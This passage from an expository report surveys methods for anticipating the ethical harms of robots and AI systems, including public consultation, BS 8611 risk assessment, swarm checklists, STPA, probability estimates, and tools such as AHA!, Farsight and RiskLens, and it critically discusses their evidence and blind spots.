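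Tantalaki and colleagues argue for including lay people because they may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. That is plausible, but a study in which everyone judges the same biases against the same types of harm tests it poorly, because a patient who thinks of an unexpected harm cannot report it. An open question before the vignettes would let patients name such harms, and if experts answered it too, the researchers could see which harms only one group had named.

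### How much influence participants have

Consultation can range from a formality to letting the people consulted run the project. In 2023, Delgado and colleagues set out four levels of participation in AI design. Barnett and colleagues used these levels to classify scenario studies, and the examples in the table come from their review.

| Level | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
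| Consult | Rate, rank or comment on what the researchers have prepared | Older adults explained how a voice assistant should behave when giving health information |
| Include | Change options that the researchers first created | Social housing tenants adapted a story about smart devices to their own homes |
| Collaborate | Help to create the material, with less authority than the researchers | Journalists explored a tool for detecting deepfakes through a role-playing game |
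| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome, at least as equal partners | Indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola imagined green energy technology for themselves |

By these definitions, the Delphi study consulted its panel, because the experts could comment at length but the risks and the severity scale stayed the same. Six experts who tested the survey beforehand had more influence over it. When they objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophic financial loss, Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion. ECHO also consults its participants, because the researchers choose the biases and write the vignettes. Members of the public who write scenarios come closer to collaboration because they help create the material, although the researchers still choose the prompt and interpret the answers.

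A poorly designed question can make even an expert's answer unreliable. The Delphi survey asked about the welfare of AI systems, but its scale described harm to people and institutions. Experts had to adapt the column on human rights, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant. Vignettes for the public can have the same problem, and researchers are less likely to notice it because a participant who finds a question odd may just pick an answer.

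Giving people more influence over a project does not necessarily help them anticipate its harms. Local people who own a project can choose which problems matter, but they may not know that a robot's camera can recognise faces. Researchers often consult non-experts, who wrote or judged the scenarios in 64% of the studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed. In all five studies at the "own" level, non-experts alone created the scenarios.

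### Judging a machine nobody has met

Most patients have never shared a corridor with twelve robots, so when asked about it, they may describe robots from films or say that everything sounds fine. Showing them a video or a prototype helps, but a polished demonstration by the manufacturer could make the robots look more reliable than they will be.

In some of the studies reviewed by Barnett and colleagues, researchers made unfamiliar technology easier to discuss by starting from familiar places. Members of Namibian and Angolan communities walked through their own surroundings and talked about what technology could do there. Other researchers used storyboards without text in a Moroccan community where many people could not read, and recorded spoken scenarios for blind people and people with low vision. In 19 of the 59 studies, researchers based scenarios on what they had observed in the communities.

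Hospital staff could use a similar approach by asking patients about their day before mentioning robots. A patient knows when she walks to the bathroom, where she stops to rest and which noises wake her. An engineer can then compare her account with the robots' planned routes, so the patient does not have to predict what the robots will do.

### What happens to the answers

Even a well-run consultation may change nothing. Barnett and colleagues classified how much influence participants had over the scenarios, not over the technology. A group could write an entire story about hospital robots and still have no say in whether the hospital buys them.

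The Delphi panel assigned most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but it found that users and affected people had the most to lose. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer who slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Even a developer who listens carefully to the public may therefore have a reason to ignore what it hears.

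Researchers can at least check whether anyone responds to the concerns raised. MIT Sloan reports that the Delphi team next plans to study the public documents of influential AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concerns. A hospital could allow a similar check on a smaller scale by publishing each concern its patients raised, along with what it changed or why it changed nothing. It would have to consult patients before signing the contract, while it can still ask for different routes or fewer robots.

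## Analysing a design for ethical hazards

Stories and consultations produce concerns in whatever order people think of them. Safety engineers prefer to work through a design in a fixed order, so they can tell which parts they have covered. Some of their methods now address ethical harms as well as injuries. Ethical risk assessment starts from a list of hazards, while system-theoretic process analysis starts from a diagram of who controls what.

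### Ethical risk assessment under BS 8611

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, centres on a table of 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A hospital assessing delivery robots this way would take five steps.

1. **Describe the robots and everyone they may affect.** The description covers what the robots do, what their sensors record and where they will work. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) asks whether each group of people can make decisions about the system, whether they are exposed to its risks and whether they benefit from it. Hospital managers choose the robots and gain from them. Patients share the corridor with the robots but have no say, so they depend on the managers' judgment.
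2. **Go through the hazards.** The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. For each hazard, the assessor asks how it could arise on these wards. A confused patient might, for example, take a robot's recorded voice for a nurse and tell it about her pain.
3. **Rate each risk**, in words or in numbers.
4. **Assign a mitigation.** The standard prefers a design without the hazard to a safeguard added afterwards.
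5. **Plan how to check the mitigation.** The standard suggests six methods: trials with users, verification of the software, advice from experts, a legal review, tests of compliance, and a study of economic and social effects.

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a guide for machine builders, reproduces one complete row of the table. The hazard is that a robot places inappropriate trust in a human, and the risk is "malign or inadequate human control". To mitigate this, the designers give the robot a model of appropriate human control. According to a comment in the row, the robot should also be able to reach a safe state. The methods of checking are software verification and expert guidance. In the hospital, a visitor might order a robot carrying medicine to follow him to the car park. The robot should refuse and wait somewhere safe, and testers can check whether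 it does.

Under the standard, designers should also make ethical risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a robot should generally pose no more ethical risk than a person doing the same job. This comparison is useful for judging the risk that a robot will be rude to patients, since human porters can be rude too, but less useful for a robot that films every corridor it enters, because porters don't do that.

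Robots that learn need more attention because two identical robots may learn different things and come to pose different risks. Under the standard, designers and operators should be able to identify such changes in each robot. Checking a design is also difficult, because it may be acceptable to some groups of users but not to others.

These details come from the first edition of BS 8611, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which remained current until March 2023. For the revision, BSI planned to update the hazard table, the ethical guidelines and the advice on checking. BSI also warned that the proposed mitigations might not be enough in every scenario. BS 8611 is guidance, so no manufacturer can claim to comply with it.

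The 20 hazards are still a list, but the table requires more detail than a list of principles does. An assessor who writes "deception" must also say what could happen, what the designers will change and how to tell whether the change worked.

### A fictional toy and a real one

In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues tried the method on two toys. One is RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. It crawls, tells stories, recognises its owner's face and lets parents watch and speak to their child through it.

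The team listed 13 hazards and rated four of them high, eight medium and one low. Several ratings led to changes in the design. The team recommended removing the bear's childminding function because they thought it too dangerous for parents to rely on. To stop a child from playing obsessively, they suggested that the bear sometimes say it needs to sleep. They also wanted the bear to have a data logger, because nobody could investigate an accident without one.

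Purrble is a small plush toy animal that children calm by stroking. It vibrates like a racing heart when it is "anxious" and purrs when soothed. The team found that its fur was not washable, although siblings or a whole class might share the toy. They also worried that a child might come to depend on it and panic when its batteries ran out.

In the Purrble assessment, the team did not rate the hazard that the toy might affect relationships at home, for instance in a foster family, because they decided there were too many possible situations to assess in that study. A fixed table works better for rating a physical hazard, such as a hard battery pack, than a change in family life. To assess effects on family life, an assessor could write scenarios about several families and rate the risk in each.

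### Two levels of review for a swarm

In their paper on swarm ethics, Winfield and colleagues argue that assessors must look for hazards, risks and mitigations both in the individual robots and in the swarm as a whole. Their main reason is emergent behaviour. Swarm robots also make most decisions for themselves, and there may be too many of them for a person to follow.

The paper builds on ten questions from *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020). The example there is an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that measure pollution in a harbour and show the results with coloured lights. The table puts the questions in plain words and uses Winfield's division into robot and swarm levels.

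| Question | Level | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this an ethical use of a swarm? | Swarm | Monitoring pollution is a public good, but the designers must consider privacy |
| 2. Does it comply with the law? | Swarm | Maritime and environmental rules apply |
| 3. Can anyone analyse its failures? | Swarm | A "black box" stores recent actions and sensor readings |
| 4. Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | Swarm | An operator can broadcast a message that stops the robots |
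| 5. Can one robot cause physical harm? | Robot | A seabird could eat a robot that is too small |
| 6. Can the swarm cause physical harm? | Swarm | The robots could change how animals feed, or damage boats by crowding together |
| 7. Can one robot's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Robot | A disturbed sensor produces the wrong colour and worries people nearby |
| 8. Can a failure of the swarm's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Swarm | The swarm misses real pollution or raises a false alarm |
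| 9. Can someone hack one robot? | Robot | An attacker reprograms it |
| 10. Can someone subvert the swarm? | Swarm | An attacker adds robots that report false readings |

Seven of the ten questions concern the whole swarm, so a review of one robot would leave most of the table empty. Hunt and Hauert also mention a warehouse where robots might together block the exit routes. Each robot could pass a collision test and still help block them.

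Assessors need to check the answers against each other. After the stop message in question 4, the robots gather in one part of the harbour for collection. That kind of crowding is the hazard covered by question 6, so the designers would have to choose a place where a hundred robots can gather harmlessly. Hunt and Hauert made the questions overlap on purpose, so that assessors would consider the same danger in different ways. They call the checklist preliminary and do not claim that their answers are exhaustive.

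### The courier swarm

Winfield and colleagues worked through four fictional swarms. In one of them, neighbourhoods own small ground robots that wait on every floor or street corner. A resident can call one to carry a parcel, a pastry from the café or something borrowed from a neighbour. For longer journeys, the robots pass items to each other. The assessment lists ten risks:

| Risk | Level | Proposed mitigation |
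|---|---|---|
| Local people do not trust the swarm | High | Communities help to design the robots, and own and control them |
| Some people have no access to the robots | High | Government pays for robots in every community |
| Robots collide with people or block important routes | Medium | Small, visible, audible robots that avoid crowding together |
| The swarm collects sensitive information | Medium | Robots process only the data they need, on board, and delete it regularly |
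| People use the swarm for crime, such as carrying drugs | Medium | Senders identify themselves, and authorities check random parcels |
| Delivery workers lose jobs | Medium | The swarm focuses on unmet needs, and customers can ask for a human |
| Nobody knows who owns or operates the robots | Medium | Each robot displays its owner and contact details |
| The robots' design is unsustainable | Medium | Robots that are easy to maintain and recycle |
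| Easy delivery encourages overconsumption | Medium | The swarm supports sharing and local shops |
| People receive goods they did not agree to | Low | Recipients consent before a robot sets out |

Some ethical hazards would be hard to find by inspecting a robot. Discussing jobs, Winfield and colleagues point out that a postal worker also chats with people and looks out for them. A customer who can ask for a human delivery keeps some of that contact, but the person who most needs that contact may be too shy to ask or may not know about the option.

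The levels estimate how likely each risk is but leave out severity, which is part of the BS 8611 definition of ethical risk. Drug smuggling and overconsumption are both rated "medium", although a neighbourhood would probably want to deal with one of them first. Adding columns for severity and for the risk that remains after mitigation would help.

The remedies for the two high risks also conflict. Community ownership is meant to build trust, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that equal access may require a centralised service. The parcel checks could also create a security risk. If authorities use a master key to open the robots, anyone who steals the key could open them too.

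The other three cases involve firefighting aircraft, floating pollution sensors and tiny robots that treat cancer inside the body. The firefighting swarm might put out a barbecue, so the assessment calls for human approval before the aircraft attack a fire. In the cancer case, a single robot can probably do almost no harm, and most of the danger comes from trillions of them interacting. Winfield and colleagues intended all four cases to highlight important issues, not to analyse any of them thoroughly. The cases are examples of what an assessment can contain and cannot be used to estimate how many real harms it would find.

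### Reviewing before and after design

Winfield and colleagues place the assessment within a swarm's life cycle. The developers first present the idea to stakeholders, such as residents, regulators and environmental groups, who may reject it. If they don't reject it, the design team writes the requirements, and a team of designers and stakeholders carries out an ethical risk assessment of them. Design starts only after this team has minimised the risks.

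The engineers then test the design in simulation and with real robots, and verify that it meets its specification. In a second ethical review, reviewers check whether the designers carried out the agreed mitigations and assess choices that nobody could have assessed earlier, such as the materials in the robots. If they find an unacceptable risk, the design goes back for changes, new tests and another review.

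Reviewing twice eases the Collingridge dilemma, because the first review comes while changes are still easy to make and the second comes once there is a detailed design to assess. The second review also lets stakeholders ask whether the swarm still offers the promised benefit, which a team busy reducing risks may forget to check.

A governance board continues to oversee the system once it is in use. The board can order changes, and it monitors the system most closely during an initial probationary period. The whole life cycle is a proposal, and its designers had no commercial swarm to test it on.

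### System-theoretic process analysis

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts first identify the losses people want to avoid, then examine how the parts of a system control one another. Engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, and the hazards that can lead to them. Here a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "a robot is blocking the only way out".
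2. They draw the control structure. Each controller sends commands to something it controls and receives feedback about its state. A controller may be a person, a team or a program.
3. They take each command, called a control action, and ask how it could become unsafe.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why someone or something might give the unsafe command.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. The third stage is systematic because the analyst has to check every command in the diagram for all four.

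### Three robots and a hallway

In an invented example, a grandmother who uses a walking frame lives in the household with two robot vacuum cleaners and a robot arm, and has to go through the hallway to reach the kitchen. The vacuum cleaners clean the hallway, and the arm, which in this version is on wheels, tidies it. Each machine does exactly what its manufacturer specified: it works in the hallway for no more than two hours a day, stops if anyone comes near, and waits for the others to finish before it starts.

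The analysts begin with the losses. One is that a resident is injured, and another is that a resident can no longer use her home freely. For the second loss, they identify the hazard that the hallway is never quiet when she needs it. They then draw the control structure, which looks like this in table form:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The three robots, through two apps | Set start times and daily limits | A "job finished" message from each robot |
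| Each robot's program | That robot's motors | Start, pause, stop | Obstacles, dirt, whether another robot is working |
| The two manufacturers | Their own robots' programs | Send updates | Fault reports |

In this table, the grandmother controls nothing and sends no feedback. The table also has no controller for the total time the robots spend in the hallway. The analysts now apply the four prompts to the command "start work in the hallway".

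| Way of being unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Not given | Objects stay on the floor, and the grandmother trips |
| Given when it does harm | A robot starts while she is walking past |
| Given at the wrong time | A robot starts at night and wakes her |
| Lasts for the wrong time | The robots work one after another from nine until three, and she stays in bed |

The last row shows a harm that testing any one robot would miss. Two hours of cleaning is reasonable, but three robots taking turns clean for six hours. The loss scenario explains why nobody notices. On days when she has given up and stays in bed, the robots meet no one in the hallway, finish on time and report success, so the owners get the best feedback on those days.

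Analysts can turn a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. Here the constraint would be that the hallway must stay quiet for an agreed part of every morning. Limiting each robot separately would not be enough to enforce this, so the owners need one timetable for all three machines, and both manufacturers have to support it. A button that lets the grandmother clear the hallway would also give her some control.

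*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that the whole may be hazardous even if each AI system in it works exactly as trained. STPA is well suited to such cases because it can identify hazards that arise without any part failing.

But the analysts did not learn about the grandmother from STPA. If they had named only injury and damaged furniture as losses, the fourth prompt might have led them to worn carpets. Analysts must first learn what residents value, so STPA still depends on good consultation. The diagram is also limited because it represents every relationship as commands and feedback, and much of family life is neither.

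### Early trials in machine learning

Companies that develop machine learning had little experience with these methods a few years ago. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on social and ethical risks (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). They introduced the practitioners to STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

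In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst breaks a product or process into its functions and identifies how each could fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. A failure scored 8, 3 and 5 has a risk priority number of 120. The method helps to rank known failures, but there was no failure to score in the case of the vacuum cleaners in the hallway.

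The practitioners liked the structure that both methods offered, and many appreciated that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses. They were less sure how to draw a control structure for a model with no defined use or with many uses. Time and incentives were also obstacles, since product teams wanted to launch. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Most of the interviewees had never used STPA, so these were first impressions.

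In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods on text-to-image models. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who developed, evaluated or released such models. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of the product. Each analysis took the lead researcher about 10 to 12 hours.

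FMEA identified 22 possible failures in the data stage, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. One was that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might not respond correctly to the language of artists from those groups. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

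STPA also produced 22 results for the data stage, all unsafe control actions, and it found problems in coordination between people that FMEA had missed. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Testing the finished model could reveal a bad image but not that late requirements had caused it.

Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they relied on what developers told them. They did not follow a product to see whether the predicted problems occurred. The study is good evidence that the methods can produce specific concerns from little technical information, but weaker evidence that these are the most important ones.

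More recent work applies STPA to the most capable AI systems, mainly to the danger that people lose control of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards and inverts them into constraints. One is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A hospital could apply the same rule to its robots by reviewing its precautions whenever an update lets the robots do something new.

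### From a chain of events to a probability

STPA does not say how likely a harm is. A company that has found forty hazards and can afford to fix ten will want some idea. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that estimates should be built on scenarios. The analyst breaks a scenario into steps and, as in the example of the Lindqvists' dinner, multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each given the earlier ones. For four steps A, B, C and D, the formula is

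P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a town wants to know whether courier robots could discourage a wheelchair user from going out. The numbers in this example are invented and cover one street over one year.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| A. Robots regularly gather outside her building | 0.4 |
| B. They block the ramp | 0.5 |
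| C. The operator does not solve the problem within a month | 0.3 |
| D. She starts going out less | 0.5 |

The result is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. In a town with 100 such streets, the planners should expect about three cases a year.

An error in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion. If the true value of C is 0.6, the result doubles to 6%. Errors in several factors multiply, so fairly modest errors in all four can make a rare problem look common, or the reverse. If every estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true probability is about five times the estimate (1.5⁴), or 15%. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the true probability is about 0.6%.

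Errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. With four independent errors, each typically a factor of 1.5, the typical error in the result is a factor of about 1.5^√4, or 2.25. This gives a range from 1.3% to 6.8%. But the same optimistic team often makes all the estimates, and then the errors don't cancel because they are all in the same direction.

The word "given" matters because the probability of each step can depend on the earlier steps. If operators leave only 10% of all complaints unsolved for a month, an analyst who used 0.1 for step C would get 1% instead of 3%. The higher figure may be right because robots regularly gather where the operator is careless, and careless operators are also slow to respond. Touzet and colleagues criticise published AI risk estimates for often neglecting such dependencies.

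The recommended tools include Monte Carlo simulations and Bayesian networks. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst replaces each single number with a range of possible values, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times. The output is a spread of results, which shows the uncertainty that a single figure such as "3%" leaves out. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with a probability for each link, so analysts can see which events affect which and update the estimates when new evidence arrives. Both tools give unreliable results if their inputs are poor.

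Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates because they make scenarios easier to compare and show where a mitigation would help most. They also warn that people tend to trust a figure because it looks precise. Broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%", may suit a new technology better than exact figures. In the five industries they examined, including aviation and nuclear power, regulators and companies combine probabilities with strict requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A town might similarly decide that robots must never block a ramp, whatever the estimated probability.

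The 3% also covers only one way the harm could happen. The wheelchair user might stay home because the robots film her, or because she once got stuck behind a broken one. Each cause needs its own estimate, and nobody can estimate a cause they haven't thought of.

### Separate people for stories and estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep adding to the list of possible routes to harm. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the second and third groups. Each story about a catastrophe nobody had thought of moves it from the third group to the second, where people can estimate its risk.

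One group writes a detailed story about how AI leads to a catastrophe. A separate group, with experience in insurance, estimates how likely the events are to happen within a given period and how large the losses would be. The organisers combine these estimates with what is known about real events, publish the result and commission another story. US insurers already do something similar when a government programme asks them to estimate their losses from a detailed, hypothetical terrorist attack.

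Keeping the groups apart helps because someone who has spent a week on a vivid story may find it hard to call it unlikely. It also lets the writers include stories that would be hard to assess. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include moments when a different action would have prevented the disaster, which gives decision-makers something to change.

In a simple version of the calculation, estimators multiply the number of events per year by the average loss per event to get the expected yearly loss. If they thought a certain failure of a courier swarm would happen once in 20 years and cost £2 million, that failure would add £100,000 to the expected yearly loss. These figures are invented too, and an error in either the frequency or the cost would change the result in proportion.

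The argument that this process improves on past experience comes from a mathematical model that assumes, among other things, that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues do not report a trial with real underwriters. The process is also designed for catastrophes with large losses, whereas a grandmother staying in bed would not lead to an insurance claim. A robot manufacturer could still divide the work in the same way, with one team writing the stories and another estimating how many households each story might affect and how badly. The second team could describe the harm in words where a monetary estimate does not fit.

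## Drawing on past incidents and language models

A small team soon runs out of ideas about what could go wrong. It can quickly find more by searching records of past AI failures for any that could recur in the new product, or by describing the product to a language model and asking who might use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Several tools combine the two methods.

### A catalogue of past harms

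*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a searchable catalogue of harms from digital technology. The researchers collected 42,405 articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology magazines. They used GPT-3.5 to remove articles that described no undesirable consequence and to briefly summarize the harm in each of the 2,616 that remained. They checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate.

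Nine computer scientists then listed harms from technology in their own field. On average, they named 6.11 from memory, found another 3.88 by searching the web, and added 7.00 more with BLIP. Seven additions is a good result because BLIP always came last, when they had already run out of ideas. But each harm in the catalogue had already appeared in a magazine, so the study shows that people can learn about harms that are new to them, not that they can find harms nobody has reported.

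### Asking a language model for harms and uses

AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", uses an ethical matrix like the one in ECHO. In the version that Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe, the columns are ways the system could go wrong, such as a false positive or a false negative. Each cell contains a short, unfinished story. For example, you might be a job applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected, and the story stops before explaining why this may harm you. A person or a language model then completes it.

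The researchers tried this on five systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease. GPT-3 and 98 online workers produced 4,113 endings, of which only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. For the hiring system, the workers named about 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 named 10.9, and together they named 13.6. But the combined set had twice as many answers, so asking either source for more answers might also have increased the variety.

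Nine professionals who work on responsible AI brainstormed harms for one of the systems and then read AHA!'s suggestions. All nine found sensible harms in the suggestions that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators. Some worried that teams would have to sort through hundreds of suggestions.

The columns in AHA! describe errors, but Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that a system's intended use can also cause harm. The three robots that kept a grandmother out of her hallway made no errors, so to find that harm, an assessor would need to add a column for a system that works as specified.

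*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts with a technology's possible uses instead. GPT-4 lists the uses, names who would operate the system and whom it would affect, and classifies each use under the EU's AI Act. The researchers tested it on facial recognition. They expected GPT-4 to return mostly well-known uses without guidance, so they gave it 46 areas of life to cover, 40 from the Act and its amendments and six from a discussion among eight people in their research group.

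ExploreGen's list of uses covered 96% of those in a review of the literature. About 12% of the uses on the list, such as identifying illegal loggers, had no match among the three million research papers the team searched. The team also ran nine small studies with 25 practitioners. Compliance experts judged 94.5% of the legal classifications correct. The developers, who did not see those classifications, thought most uses were only slightly risky for society, although ExploreGen had rated over half of them high-risk or prohibited. Developers may therefore need more than a list of uses to notice the harms.

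### What people remember afterwards

Farsight works inside the software that people use to write prompts. It shows news reports about incidents that resemble the user's application, and uses a language model to suggest uses and harms. In the full version, users can also expand a tree of uses, affected people and harms, and edit every entry.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could anticipate harms after they stopped using the tool. They asked 42 people who build applications with language models to list the harms an email summariser might cause. Each participant then assessed a different application with Farsight, a simpler version (Farsight Lite), or a written guide that included a taxonomy of harms. Finally, they all listed the harms an article summariser might cause, without help.

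| Tool | People | Average change in harms named unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The Farsight study is better evidence than the other three because it includes a comparison group and measures a skill that participants kept, at least until the end of the session. At first, most participants focused on technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more of them considered people who would never use the application and harms that can occur even when it works properly.

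Seven raters who did not know which tool each harm came from judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the study could easily have missed a change in quality.

Participants rated the panel of past incidents lower than Farsight's other features, partly because some incidents had little to do with their prompts. A search tool for incidents needs a good way to identify relevant ones.

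### How RiskLens scores an incident

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) try to anticipate ethical harms from new AI deployments. Their dataset contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website for product launches. They use GPT-4o to describe each incident and product by the same eight features: technology type, model class, application domain, deployment setting, scale, target users, method of interaction and type of output.

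RiskLens then scores each incident for relevance to the new product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text · s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. Each β is a weight, s measures how similar the two written descriptions are, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a family controls its two robot vacuum cleaners and robot arm through one phone app. The table scores two invented incidents for this product, with invented weights and only four features. In the first, a robot lawnmower injures a pet. In the second, a chatbot app shows users other people's conversations.

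| Term | Weight | Lawnmower | Chatbot app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.2 | match: 1.2 | 0 |
| Application domain | 1.0 | match: 1.0 | 0 |
| Deployment setting | 0.8 | 0 | match: 0.8 |
| Target users | 0.6 | match: 0.6 | match: 0.6 |
| Text similarity | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Constant | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Score after the sigmoid | | 0.75 | 0.38 |

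The lawnmower ranks higher because it is also a household robot. RiskLens passes the five highest-scoring incidents to a language model, which writes scenarios of how similar failures could happen in the new product and suggests mitigations. Users can see and change the ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

To set the actual weights, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six criteria, such as contextual relevance, and then trained the weights so that the scores came close to those ratings. Technology type received the largest weight (1.178), followed by application domain (1.058).

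### What the win rates measure

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a generic baseline that ranks incidents only by how similar their descriptions are to the product's. They used 50 products that were not in the training data. GPT-4o was given one incident from each method, without labels showing which method had selected it, and chose the more relevant one. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

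The original model did almost as well on 150 products from the following twenty months, winning 85.3% of comparisons. This was a useful test of whether the method keeps working as the market changes, because autonomous agents had grown from 1% of the products to 18%.

In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant described the earlier judgment as "just like a gut feeling" and said the incidents helped to justify it. But the study had no control group, and an hour of thinking about risk without the tool might also have improved the plans.

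The participants also noted that the eight features omitted considerations such as vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the model, which then won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%) against the baseline. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from better recommendations, because the researchers had also used the same participants' feedback to rewrite the judging criteria.

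All three win rates measure how relevant an incident seemed, not whether the harm later occurred. GPT-4o also assigned the features, rated the training pairs and judged the comparisons, so a model trained to reproduce its ratings has an advantage over a baseline that never saw them. The researchers partly checked for this by judging 50 pairs themselves, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. A stronger test would follow the products after launch and count how many of the recommended failures happened.

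### What incident databases leave out

A search of past incidents can find only what someone has recorded. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, so a gradual harm, such as a grandmother slowly ceasing to leave her bedroom, would not qualify.

Incident databases use different definitions, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD counts only harm that occurred. Established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If a delivery robot in one hospital stops just before hitting a patient's drip stand, other hospitals will probably never hear about it.

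Records may also lack the information an assessor needs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the context of a failure is particularly difficult to preserve when several AI agents are involved. A report may state that two robots blocked a fire exit but omit the messages that led them there. Automatic monitoring also misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

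Publicity affects which harms look common. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 68 documented conversations in which a language model application misbehaved, selected from over 700 incidents. Damage to reputation made up almost 90% of the harm to the organisations running the applications. The researchers think that relying on public reports probably influenced this result, which makes sense because a failure that stays private seldom damages anyone's reputation.

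An assessor also cannot calculate a probability from the number of incidents alone, because the databases count failures but not the occasions when nothing went wrong. Forty reports about chatbots and one about delivery robots do not show that chatbots are riskier, since far more people use chatbots.

### Do the blind spots of lists return?

Incident search and language models both draw on what people have already written, so they may miss the same harms that lists miss. Buçinca and colleagues warn that, in AHA!, GPT-3 and the online workers may reflect the same "status quo". *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) also asks which kinds of harm different models can generate descriptions of, given the biases in their training data.

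Some tools build a list of risk categories into their prompts. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt that asks GPT-4.1 to describe a risk in under ten words and choose from six DeepMind categories, the same six that proved too narrow for the MIT AI Risk Repository. A more capable model given the same prompt would still be limited to these categories.

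Later tools can also inherit gaps from earlier ones. Rao and colleagues describe RiskRAG, which combines ExploreGen with past incidents and risks from other developers' model cards. Without careful selection, such a tool may miss the same risks those developers left out.

Using different sources can reduce the problem. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* reports an attempt to train language models on harms described in the news, because frameworks written by experts may overlook effects on social behaviour and culture. News reports may help people anticipate fraud, which is common in recorded incidents but rare in developers' lists. They are less likely to help people anticipate a slow change in one family's habits.

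The user studies do not show how serious the problem is. BLIP, AHA! and Farsight all helped people name harms they had not thought of, but those harms may already have been familiar to many others. ExploreGen produced uses, rather than harms, that were missing from the papers its researchers searched, and people had supplied the areas of life to cover.

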